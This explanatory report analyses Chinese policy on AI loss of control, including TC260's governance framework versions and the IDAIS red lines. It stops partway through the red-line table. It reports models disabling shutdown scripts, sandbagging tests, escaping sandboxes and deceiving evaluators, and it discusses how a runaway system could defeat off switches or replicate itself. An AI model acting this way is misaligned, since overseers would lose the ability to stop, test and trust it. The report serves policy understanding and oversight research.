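# Chinese official and expert positions on risks from autonomous and embodied AI

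## Who speaks for China on AI risk, and what the key terms mean

China and the United States lead the development of advanced AI, and Chinese officials and scientists have expressed concern that such systems could one day escape human control. They have done so in Communist Party documents, speeches by President Xi Jinping, technical guidance for companies and joint statements with Western scientists. The central text is the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), which TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published in 2024 and revised in 2025 and 2026. The 2024 version already raised the possibility that AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2026 version added a separate class of risks from robots and other AI-controlled machines.

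These texts have very different authors, and only some are binding. Some of their key terms have no exact English equivalent.

### Five terms

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can begin with limited failures. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that kept working after a shutdown instruction by rewriting or disabling the script meant to stop them. An engineer can still cut the power to such a model, but people would have lost control of it if every attempt to stop it failed.

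An *AI agent* does more than answer questions: it plans and carries out tasks using software tools. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip searches for flights, fills in the forms and pays. Chinese regulators define the term more broadly. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), their May 2026 guidelines define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" and add that agents are fast becoming part of both cyberspace and the physical world. That wording could include some robots. Official Chinese texts use the word 智能体, literally "intelligent body", though it doesn't imply hardware. DigiChina's *Lexicon* also lists terms built on 代理, the ordinary word for a representative or proxy.

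*Embodied AI* (具身智能) senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. *China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (陈, 2026), a report for the state portal China.org.cn, defines it similarly as machines that can perceive, decide and act in the physical world. A warehouse robot that detects a fallen box and plans how to lift it qualifies, but a welding arm that repeats one programmed movement does not. China's stock of industrial robots, the world's largest according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, is therefore a poor measure of how much embodied AI the country has.

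*Autonomous replication* means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human approval and help. For example, a model might copy its own files to another server and start running the copy.

*Autonomous physical capability* is the ability of AI-run machines to build things, make repairs, deliver supplies or use force without human involvement. The nearest everyday example is the "lights-out" factory, which needs no lighting because no one works on the floor. Robots load the machines, assemble the parts and carry away the finished goods, but only until something breaks or supplies run out. People still deliver the raw materials, free jammed robot arms, keep the electricity on and make the spare chips.

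### Why dependence on people matters

Suppose an AI system has copied itself to rented servers and ignores instructions to stop. It still depends on people who own the chips, supply the power, and replace failed drives and cooling fans. When the chips wear out, new ones come from factories with large workforces and suppliers in many countries. At each of these points, people can stop the system without its cooperation by cutting the power, withholding repairs, or refusing to supply chips.

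None of this is a guarantee. The copies may sit in several countries, and the people who look after the servers may not know what is running on them. A capable system might pay or deceive those people. Shutting the system down would also disrupt any hospital or power grid that relies on it. Still, the humans' chances improve with time, because hardware that nobody maintains eventually fails.

If machines did the repairs, ran the power stations and made the chips, that advantage would disappear, because people could no longer stop the system by withdrawing their labour. They would have to break into it or attack the machines, some of which might be able to fight back. Replication would also become more dangerous. Software copies itself quickly, but only onto existing computers, and machines that built more computers would remove that limit.

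Industry today is a long way from such a closed loop. Even China's humanoid-robot makers depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, MERICS found, although they are quickly moving the rest of their hardware supply chain into China. It is best to treat autonomous physical capability as a matter of degree and to ask which tasks a machine still needs humans to do.

### Who issues what, and how much it binds

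Five institutions recur in the Chinese debate.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI; China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department.
- TC260, in full the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts technical standards and publishes the Framework under the CAC's guidance.
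- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the industry ministry, with research institutes of its own that work on AI.
- The foreign ministry speaks for China on AI at the United Nations and in talks with other governments.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that has represented China among the world's AI safety institutes since February 2025.

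What these bodies and others publish ranges from statute to opinion.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision or speech by Xi | Party leadership | Sets priorities for officials; no direct duty on companies |
| Law | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Binds everyone within its scope |
| Ministry rule (often titled "measures" or "provisions") | CAC, MIIT and other ministries | Binds the companies it covers |
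| Mandatory national standard | National standards authorities | Binds the products and services it covers |
| Recommended national standard | National standards authorities, with drafts from committees such as TC260 | Voluntary, unless a rule or contract makes it a condition |
| Guideline, framework or ethical norm | Ministries, TC260, expert committees | Little or no legal duty; often a preview of later rules |
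| Court ruling | Courts | Binds the parties to the case |
| State-media article or scientists' statement | Newspapers, agencies, individuals | Binds nobody |

The top row is the clearest example of a statement with political weight but no legal force. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This created no duty for any developer, but it put AI in a list of large threats to public safety, near food, drugs and biosecurity, as Sheehan (2024) observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*.

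A leader's phrases can also reappear in technical documents within weeks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI-safety institute, quotes Xi in July 2026 asking for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response against loss of control. TC260 included the same list, in nearly the same words, in the Framework that September. Ideas have also moved up the hierarchy. An expert committee of the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, and Sheehan found that idea echoed in the governance initiative Xi announced two years later.

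China had no national AI law as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The day before, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had promised to speed up a basic and comprehensive one. Zhejiang University published a draft in October, but it is a scholars' proposal. In 2025, lawmakers added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. It obliges the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention and supervision, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* finds no detailed duties for companies in it. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that existing laws on data, intellectual property and export control fill part of the gap.

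China has so far regulated AI mostly through ministry rules, which mostly concern what AI tells people. The CAC's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required providers to evaluate their algorithms, mainly to keep politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content from spreading. Newer rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), the weekly digest of a Chinese engineering centre for industrial cybersecurity. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that control over political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Few of China's binding rules are therefore likely to address runaway AI.

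Ministries also publish many documents that are less binding than rules. The May 2026 text on agents, for example, is a set of guidelines from the CAC, the planning commission and MIIT. The Straits Times reported that it "requires" developers to improve how they detect and block improper agent behaviour, which makes it sound more binding than guidelines usually are. For self-driving cars, a familiar form of embodied AI, the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* describes the ministries' documents as only soft law, added to traffic laws that lawmakers wrote for human drivers.

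Standards can turn non-binding guidance into binding requirements. In June 2026 TC260 issued plans for three recommended cybersecurity standards, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree. The next month the national standards administration ordered work on a mandatory standard on basic safety requirements for agent applications, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心 reported. The order only starts the drafting, and companies don't have to comply until the final standard takes effect.

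The Framework is easy to misplace on this scale, partly because news reports disagree about its author. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", and The Straits Times attributed version 2.0 to the CAC. The official notice, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names TC260 as the publisher of version 3.0 and says the CAC guided the work. The CAC's notice on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls that version a "technical document" of TC260. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark.

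Four months after version 1.0 of that benchmark, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with its comparable risk framework. This is plausible for labels, which are easy to check. Standards for keeping AI systems under control would need an equally simple test, which nobody has yet.

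Courts matter less here. The AI ruling in the June 2026 legal monthly is about copyright. The Guangzhou Internet Court held that AI illustrations did not count as a work because the claimant could not sufficiently prove the creative process.

State media need to be read with more care. *People's Daily* is the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, so an article there on a Party decision is a clue, though an imperfect one, to what the decision means. After the 2024 plenum, for example, a *People's Daily* op-ed stressed the dangers of large general-purpose models, while an official explainer of the same decision covered only jobs, privacy and international norms. *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper, printed Wen's remarks with a note that they did not necessarily represent its own view. An expert commentary on the CAC's website falls between official policy and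 personal opinion, since the regulator chose to publish it but did not adopt it as policy.

Scientists have more influence on Chinese policy than their lack of formal power suggests. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and company executives are less vocal than in the United States. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. Such access to leaders is well documented, but influence on a particular decision is much harder to show. Several such advisers back CnAISDA. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found its leaders' claim to government support credible but could not determine its exact relationship with the government. They saw no sign that the association would test models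 itself, as the British and American institutes do. Geopolitechs is more sceptical about the academics and says many of their debates have little influence on policymaking.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". Engineers who work in English use "safety" for harm a system does to its surroundings, as when a car misjudges a bend, and "security" for harm done to the system from outside, as when a hacker takes over the car. Zhao Xingyu, of Wuhan University's school of cyber science, argues that using a single word for both causes mistakes. *此安全非彼安全* (赵, 2026) describes a hypothetical review of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have covered every identified hazard. An attacker could defeat that claim with a fake software update that changes how the car perceives the road. Reviewers with one word for both problems may check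 the list of hazards without asking who can sign an update. Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*) for security, but the use of 安全 for both is long established in laws and standards.

The Chinese term 安全 can be translated as either "safety" or "security". TC260's own English text, which a European standards project republished as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), uses "safety". Two days after the framework's release, China Daily (2024) described it as a framework on AI "security". In version 3.0, the Chinese heading for 安全 risks covers models that deceive their testers, stolen training data and foreign export controls that cut off chips. An English reader who sees only "AI safety" will think of the deceptive models but not the export controls. The difference in meaning can also be political, and China Media Project argues that key parts of the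 state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

Sheehan sensibly translates 安全 as "safety/security" where the context does not settle which is meant, though it often does. Party leaders have asked for years that AI be 安全, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan reads the older uses as concerned with national security and China's own control over the technology. "Controllable" in such a sentence may mean controllable by China, rather than that a machine obeys its operator.

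The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), also covers a range of meanings. In version 3.0, TC260 uses it both for agents that escape human direction and for a single robot in a group that goes astray. The second may be a routine breakdown, so counting how often 失控 appears in official papers would overstate Chinese concern about AI takeover.

These texts differ in the risk they address, whom they bind, and whether they cover physical machines or only software, so it helps to check all three in each case. The risk may be a hacked model, forbidden political content, a robot that injures someone, or an AI system that nobody can stop. A text may bind companies, officials, only its signatories, or no one. A warning about programs that copy themselves may not cover robots, and a rule for robots may deal with collisions and privacy but not with whether anyone could still switch the machines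 off.

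## The AI Safety Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a version of the Framework every September since 2024. Each version has much the same structure, with general principles first, then a catalogue of AI risks, then countermeasures and advice for people who build and use AI systems. Over two years, the Framework's coverage of loss of control grew from one sentence about the future into a description of things AI models have already done. TC260 also added a separate class of risks for robots, which version 1.0 left out. These two changes are in different parts of the document, with few links between them.

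### Version 1.0: one sentence and one countermeasure

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024. The official English text, which SESEC republished, lists 26 risks. Thirteen are "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, as when a model's reasoning is too opaque to check or someone has tampered with its training data. The other thirteen are application risks, which arise when people use AI. TC260 sorted these by area of harm into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

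Loss of control is the last of the framework's 26 listed risks. Clause 3.2.4(c), "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", raises the possibility of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. This is a remarkably complete version of the scenario for a standards committee to publish, but it is a single sentence, with no evidence and no explanation of how one step would lead to the next. It appears under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and fertility. Self-awareness is an odd item to include, because a program could copy itself and resist shutdown without any inner life, and testers would have no agreed way to look for one.

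A table at the end of the document matches every risk with countermeasures. The only technical measure it lists for uncontrollable AI is clause 4.2.4(b), which calls for efficient emergency controls on AI systems in key sectors, including government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health. If a hospital's diagnostic system started giving dangerous advice, such controls would let staff switch it off and work without it. They would do little against the AI described in clause 3.2.4(c). If the model had copied itself to a rented server, the hospital's control would stop only the hospital's copy, and 4.2.4(b) would not call for any control on the server unless it counted as critical infrastructure. The table also lists this measure for AI's effects on the "traditional social order", so the drafters probably had no specific mechanism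 in mind for a runaway system.

The table assigns broader policies to whole groups of risks. Two of these policies look relevant to loss of control: research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and a shared system for reporting and handling AI emergencies. TC260 assigned both to inherent risks. Uncontrollable AI is grouped with application risks, whose policies are more general and include training specialists, educating the public and cooperating with other countries.

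Two clauses elsewhere in version 1.0 come closer to addressing the problem, although neither mentions it. Clause 5.1 proposes registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as systems used in particular industries, and requiring safety protection for them from design through maintenance. Regulators could at least use such a register to identify models that might be capable of what 3.2.4(c) describes. But TC260 set no figure for the threshold and did not say who would keep the register.

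Under Clause 6.3(h), users in key sectors should make sure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control". The next clause adds that they should not rely on AI completely, and should be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. This is good advice, since an organisation that can work without its AI can turn it off and keep operating. But the advice should also go to developers, who can change how a model behaves. A power company can supervise a model but usually can't change its behaviour. Version 1.0 has ten guidelines for developers, which cover testing, data security and "alignment algorithms" for values and ethics, but none covers checking whether a model would copy itself or resist shutdown.

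Version 1.0 does not use the words "robot" or "embodied", and the only bots it mentions are "social media bots", automated accounts that influence opinion. Its main physical example is self-driving, which appears beside AI-assisted diagnosis in clause 3.2.2(a). TC260 feared that AI in such settings would make things up, make wrong decisions, stop working or suffer "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks", and that people would get hurt. Loss of control here means that someone misuses or hacks the car, not that the car has aims of its own. The table matches this risk to clause 4.2.2(b), which is about tracing how customers use AI so that nobody makes weapons of mass destruction with it. The preceding clause, on keeping AI services within a preset scope, would fit a self-driving car much better, so the reference may be a mistake.

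### Version 2.0 and the off switch

TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 together with CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre. As background to the update, China Daily cited two developments since the first version, the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and the free release of small, efficient models that many more people could run. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the overall structure stayed the same, and most of the changes came from a finer classification of risks and a new system for grading them.

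Version 2.0 added a fifth principle, on loss of control, to the four in version 1.0. It also raised the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. Testers can notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak if abilities rise gradually, but with a sudden jump the first sign may come from a model already in use, so any controls would have to be in place beforehand. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

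Version 2.0 suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", as Sheehan and Singer quote it. A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically once some measurement passes a limit. One-click control presumably lets a person halt the system with a single command. A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control as its first principle and calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

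These measures are much more concrete than version 1.0's emergency controls, and they suit the failures that companies are likely to face first. A runaway system might defeat them by gaining access to the switch or by concealing the problem so that nobody thinks to press it. Someone who has to approve hundreds of an agent's decisions an hour also has little chance to use the final authority they formally hold.

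Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from such models. They found its technical countermeasure "unsatisfying" because it amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

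Version 2.0 also uses the phrase "loss of control" for a different danger. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" concerning nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from AI how to make them. An explainer by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, classes both this and uncontrollable AI as existential risks and counts their inclusion among the most important changes. TC260 addresses the weapons risk with a measure repeated almost word for word from version 1.0, which is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. Uncontrollable AI needs a different remedy, because a model trained without that material may still resist being shut down.

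The new grading system considers how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. A vision model that sorts parcels would presumably rank below the same model in a surgical robot, and a single surgical robot would rank below a fleet of ten thousand. The drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme, which Sheehan and Singer call high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". The scheme has a gap on loss of control. A powerful model still in the laboratory may be dangerous before anyone deploys it, but because it has no customers and no scale, only its intelligence counts towards its grade.

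*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) makes a proposal that would help close this gap. It recommends that Chinese regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make leading developers maintain frontier safety policies, which commit them in advance to specific safeguards if a model crosses a specified threshold of dangerous ability. The paper places these policies in the prevention and monitoring phases of China's four-phase emergency response system, whereas a circuit breaker is useful only once something has started to go wrong. Version 2.0 did recommend "establishing an AI safety assessment system", but only as guidance.

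### Version 3.0: from prediction to incident reports

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. Xinhua reported that the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", and much of the revision concerns agents. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called the Framework a benchmark for regulators, dates this shift to the end of 2025. In the full television interview, published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen describes the yearly revisions as small, quick steps. Version 1.0 dealt with inherent and application risks, version 2.0 added "derivative" risks such as the effects on jobs and ethics, and version 3.0 responds to the arrival of agents.

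TC260 made its most important change on loss of control in the list of technical flaws, where it is easy to miss. Entry 2.1.1(d), on models that depart from expected behaviour, covers a model that obtains system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, gets around safeguards, deceives its testers, hides its abilities or refuses instructions. The 2024 framework described acquiring outside resources as something AI might do in the future, around the time it became self-aware. The 2026 version puts it on the same list as hallucinations, in an entry that leaves out consciousness and describes conduct an engineer can look for in a system's logs.

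In a box beside the entry, TC260 gives examples from industry reports without naming the companies. Besides the models that disabled their shutdown scripts, it mentions models that detected a test and then performed worse on purpose or covered up what they had done, and others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident that a United Nations scientific panel reviewed a week after the Framework came out. According to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), an OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise, entered another company's systems, deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating.

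These cases expose weaknesses in the remedies in version 2.0. One-click control is of little use if the click starts a script that the model has rewritten. A model that hides its abilities from testers may also get a lower grade for intelligence than its abilities warrant, and therefore lighter safeguards. TC260 acknowledges both difficulties, writing that such behaviour poses new challenges to people's ability to control and interrupt AI and to the validity of safety tests.

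The framework treats agent risks as a separate class and divides them into four kinds. An agent may hold too many permissions or have its identity stolen. It may misunderstand its goal, or an attacker may replace the goal. Attackers may tamper with the tools it calls. They may also corrupt its memory or steal sensitive data from it. Most of these risks are familiar from computer security, but the program under attack can now send emails and move money.

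Entry 2.2.3(c) goes further and describes agents that attack computer networks on their own initiative. In this scenario, an agent with a legitimate task and no criminal directing it breaks the rules because an attack would get the task done. TC260 says this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. According to a second box, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations and broken through the limits of their test environments. The box's explanation is that agents have access to networks, programs and files, while the sandboxes meant to contain them and the live monitoring of their actions can be inadequate.

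In the preface, TC260 sees signs that AI is entering a self-accelerating phase, in which models optimise themselves and each improvement helps to produce the next. It urges vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. TC260 had described a leap in intelligence as a possibility in version 2.0, but it now sees signs of a process that could produce one.

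TC260 proposes modest measures in response. The general principles call for active study of consensus rules on catastrophic AI risk, but they don't specify who should agree on the rules or what they might forbid. Another principle repeats Xi's July call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The dangers that call for timely action now include threats to human survival, whereas version 1.0 listed only threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The principles still make innovation the first priority.

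### What can go wrong with a robot

In entry 2.2.2, TC260 divides the risks of embodied AI into four kinds. One is perception failure, in which a robot misjudges its surroundings. This can happen because attackers interfere with its sensors or feed them false signals, or because of ordinary conditions such as a blocked camera or a sudden change in light. For example, a delivery robot might lose sight of the kerb in low sun or mistake a doctored road sign for a real one.

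Failures of physical execution happen in factories, operating theatres and traffic. TC260 traces them to hallucinations in the underlying AI model, recognition errors, faulty control software and broken hardware. These failures can disrupt production, damage the robot or injure people. A hallucination is more dangerous in a surgical robot, where it can move a blade, than in a chatbot, where it produces a false sentence that a reader may catch.

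The entry on human-machine interaction covers robots that help at home, keep people company or nurse them. Its risks are the most varied of the four entries and include people misjudging what a humanlike machine is, robots violating someone's bodily boundaries, emotional dependence and manipulation, and accidents for which nobody is clearly liable. These are questions for designers and courts, since better sensors would solve few of them.

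Group coordination risks arise when many machines work together, as with warehouse robots, cars that exchange data with road infrastructure, unmanned swarms and production lines. One machine may go out of control, the protocol they share may have a flaw, or an attacker may slip a hostile machine into the group. Trouble can also emerge when every machine works as intended. For example, if a robot stops in the main aisle of a warehouse, the others may reroute into the next aisle and block it. The robots behind them then can't reach their chargers, and the warehouse comes to a halt. TC260 fears that one machine's fault will spread through the group, paralyzing the whole system and causing chains of accidents.

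TC260 sees mainly three dangers in robots: accidents, hijacking and cascading failures. It has a separate concern about machines that get too close to people. All of these dangers are plausible with present technology, and engineers can test for many of them, for example by dazzling a camera, jamming a signal, or disabling one machine in a fleet and counting how many others stop.

The Framework devotes little space to safeguards for robots. A section of about three pages covers every application risk, from agents to cyberattacks. Agents also have a nine-page appendix with its own risk-management framework, but robots have no equivalent. Robot makers therefore depend heavily on the Framework's general approach. According to the state broadcaster CCTV's report on the launch, that approach calls for safeguards that match the level of risk and for companies to build safety into every step from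 design to withdrawal from service. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV that assessment should combine companies' own tests with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. This suits robots because testers can see failures, such as dropping a patient, even if no one can explain the robot's reasoning.

### Robots and runaway AI

TC260 classifies robot risks as application risks and AI's possible escape from human control as a derivative risk. According to the preface to version 3.0, security risks spread from cyberspace to the real world as AI's links to it multiply. But this remark directly follows one about automated cyberattacks and seems to be about hacking. The term 失控 (loss of control) appears only once in the robot entries, where it refers to a single machine in a group.

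In 华侨网's transcript, Wen says that people in earlier decades carried their real-world activities into cyberspace, and that the actions of agents in cyberspace now spill out into the physical world. Wen calls this a structural shift in governance and gives it as the reason for listing agents and embodied AI separately. This reason fits agents better than robots, because a robot that hits someone because the light changed has had an engineering failure of a kind that existed before AI agents and did not spill over from cyberspace.

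Version 3.0 contains the parts of a more serious scenario in separate entries. Entry 2.1.1(d) describes a model that takes permissions and resources nobody gave it, 2.2.3(c) describes an agent that breaks into other systems to finish its task, and 2.2.2(d) describes a hostile participant that infiltrates a group of robots. That infiltrator could be an AI agent with no human attacker behind it, and the robots would then carry out physical tasks for it. The wording of the three entries allows for this, but none mentions it. A company that worked through the list item by item could take precautions against each danger without ever considering the combination.

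The worst case in the entry on groups of robots is disorder and paralysis, which also differs from the worst case for runaway AI. A runaway system that relied on robots would soon struggle to keep running if they were paralysed. A fleet that worked smoothly, kept the server halls running and ignored its owners would be much worse. All four robot entries cover machines that do harm by failing or by getting too close to people, and none covers the danger from autonomous physical capability, which depends on the machines working well.

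TC260 has considered machines replacing workers only as a problem for the workers. Version 2.0, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, warned that with AI "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished", and that demand for traditional labour would fall sharply. It did not go on to discuss the closely related risk that people lose power when their labour is no longer needed.

The main differences between the versions are as follows.

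| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Inherent and application | Adds derivative risks | Same three, with classes for agents and embodied AI |
| Loss of control | One sentence about the future, under ethics | A principle of its own; a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Reported behaviour of existing models; warning about self-improvement |
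| Main response | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final human decision | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; study of consensus rules |
| How to rank systems | Register above an unspecified threshold | Intelligence, application and scale | The same three factors |
| Physical machines | Mainly self-driving cars | No separate class | Perception, physical execution, human-machine interaction, group coordination |

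### Diplomacy or a guide to standards

How much these changes matter depends partly on whom TC260 wrote them for. If the Framework is aimed mainly at foreign governments, its passages on catastrophe may reflect the image China wants to project more than its plans. If it is mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, it is a better guide to future rules. Sheehan and Singer raised this question about version 2.0 and found evidence for both readings.

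TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that it was implementing China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promoting consensus among governments. It also backed a new AI institution within the United Nations and a stronger voice for developing countries. Every version has an official English translation, and version 3.0 has the Chinese and English in one document. State media coverage has also tended to emphasize international cooperation. Science and Technology Daily titled its report on version 2.0 *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), and China Daily cited a CNCERT/CC official on cross-border cooperation.

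Sheehan and Singer conclude, partly from the timing of its launch, that version 2.0 was primarily for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. China used the UN meetings to present a different AI initiative. Sheehan and Singer also cite the fact that version 1.0 had led to Chinese standards. Abroad, version 2.0 let China lead by example, but it was not preparation for any specific international agreement.

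This seems right and fits TC260's ordinary work. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the committee's job as turning policy from above into instructions that industry can follow. In 2023, for instance, TC260 published standards for creating a "clean" training dataset, free of all sensitive political content, so that companies could comply with the CAC's new rules on generative AI. Geopolitechs adds that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since those rules, and maintains its influence through TC260's annual updates.

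Version 3.0's call for consensus rules on catastrophic risk is best read as an invitation to other countries, and it names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a suitable platform. Its domestic reception also went beyond standards. The television interviewer asked Wen about American technology executives who wanted to slow AI development and described China's lead in AI as a danger to US national security. Wen called this one-sided and denied any necessary link between the two. The English excerpts in China Daily omit this exchange but keep Wen's appeal for trust between major countries.

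The best test of the domestic reading is which proposals became binding, and the record is uneven. Version 1.0 proposed labelling AI-generated content, and standards for this are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading. Version 3.0 may lead to more standards. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV that industry bodies could bring users and security firms together to write association standards, and even industry and national ones.

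No measure against loss of control has advanced as far as the labels. The closest is the mandatory standard on basic safety for agent applications, which officials ordered two months before version 3.0. Progress may well be slow. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks without ranking them, and Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the Party's first concern. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely to materialise soon.

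The necessary tests are also missing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped draft version 3.0, told CCTV that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Wang did not mention testing whether a model will shut down when told to.

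## The red lines signed by Chinese and Western scientists

Twenty-four scientists, policy experts and executives, 13 of whom worked in China, met in Beijing and signed a rule against AI that copies itself. TC260 published its single sentence on the subject six months later. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that four computer scientists started in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

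By April 2026 the dialogues had produced five joint statements, none of them binding. But the Beijing rule is precise enough to test on cases its signatories may not have considered, such as a robot that builds robots.

### Oxford: shut down every copy

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The text and signatures are in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four of the nineteen signatories came from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute. The signatories agreed that there was "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

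The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of developers. They called for clear red lines but did not yet draw any. If a system crossed one, it and all its copies would have to be shut down immediately, and governments would cooperate to ensure that such a shutdown remained possible.

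This goes well beyond the off switches that TC260 later recommended, because the authorities can't stop every copy unless they know where the copies are. That is presumably why the signatories put registration and data centre monitoring first.

The English and Chinese texts differ slightly on who has the final say. The English says developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines, while the Chinese says they must prove this to regulators to obtain approval (批准), which sounds more like a licensing requirement.

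### The five Beijing lines

The group met again on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as co-host. The Chinese side had grown. New names on the list published by IDAIS included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance; and several people from industry. Zhang Peng runs the AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Neither had previously expressed major concerns about the risks of the most advanced AI, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

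IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines, and its signatories said they would add to the list at later meetings.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the line limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability |
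| Power seeking | Act "to unduly increase its power and influence" | Conduct |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Mainly help given to people |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An ability |
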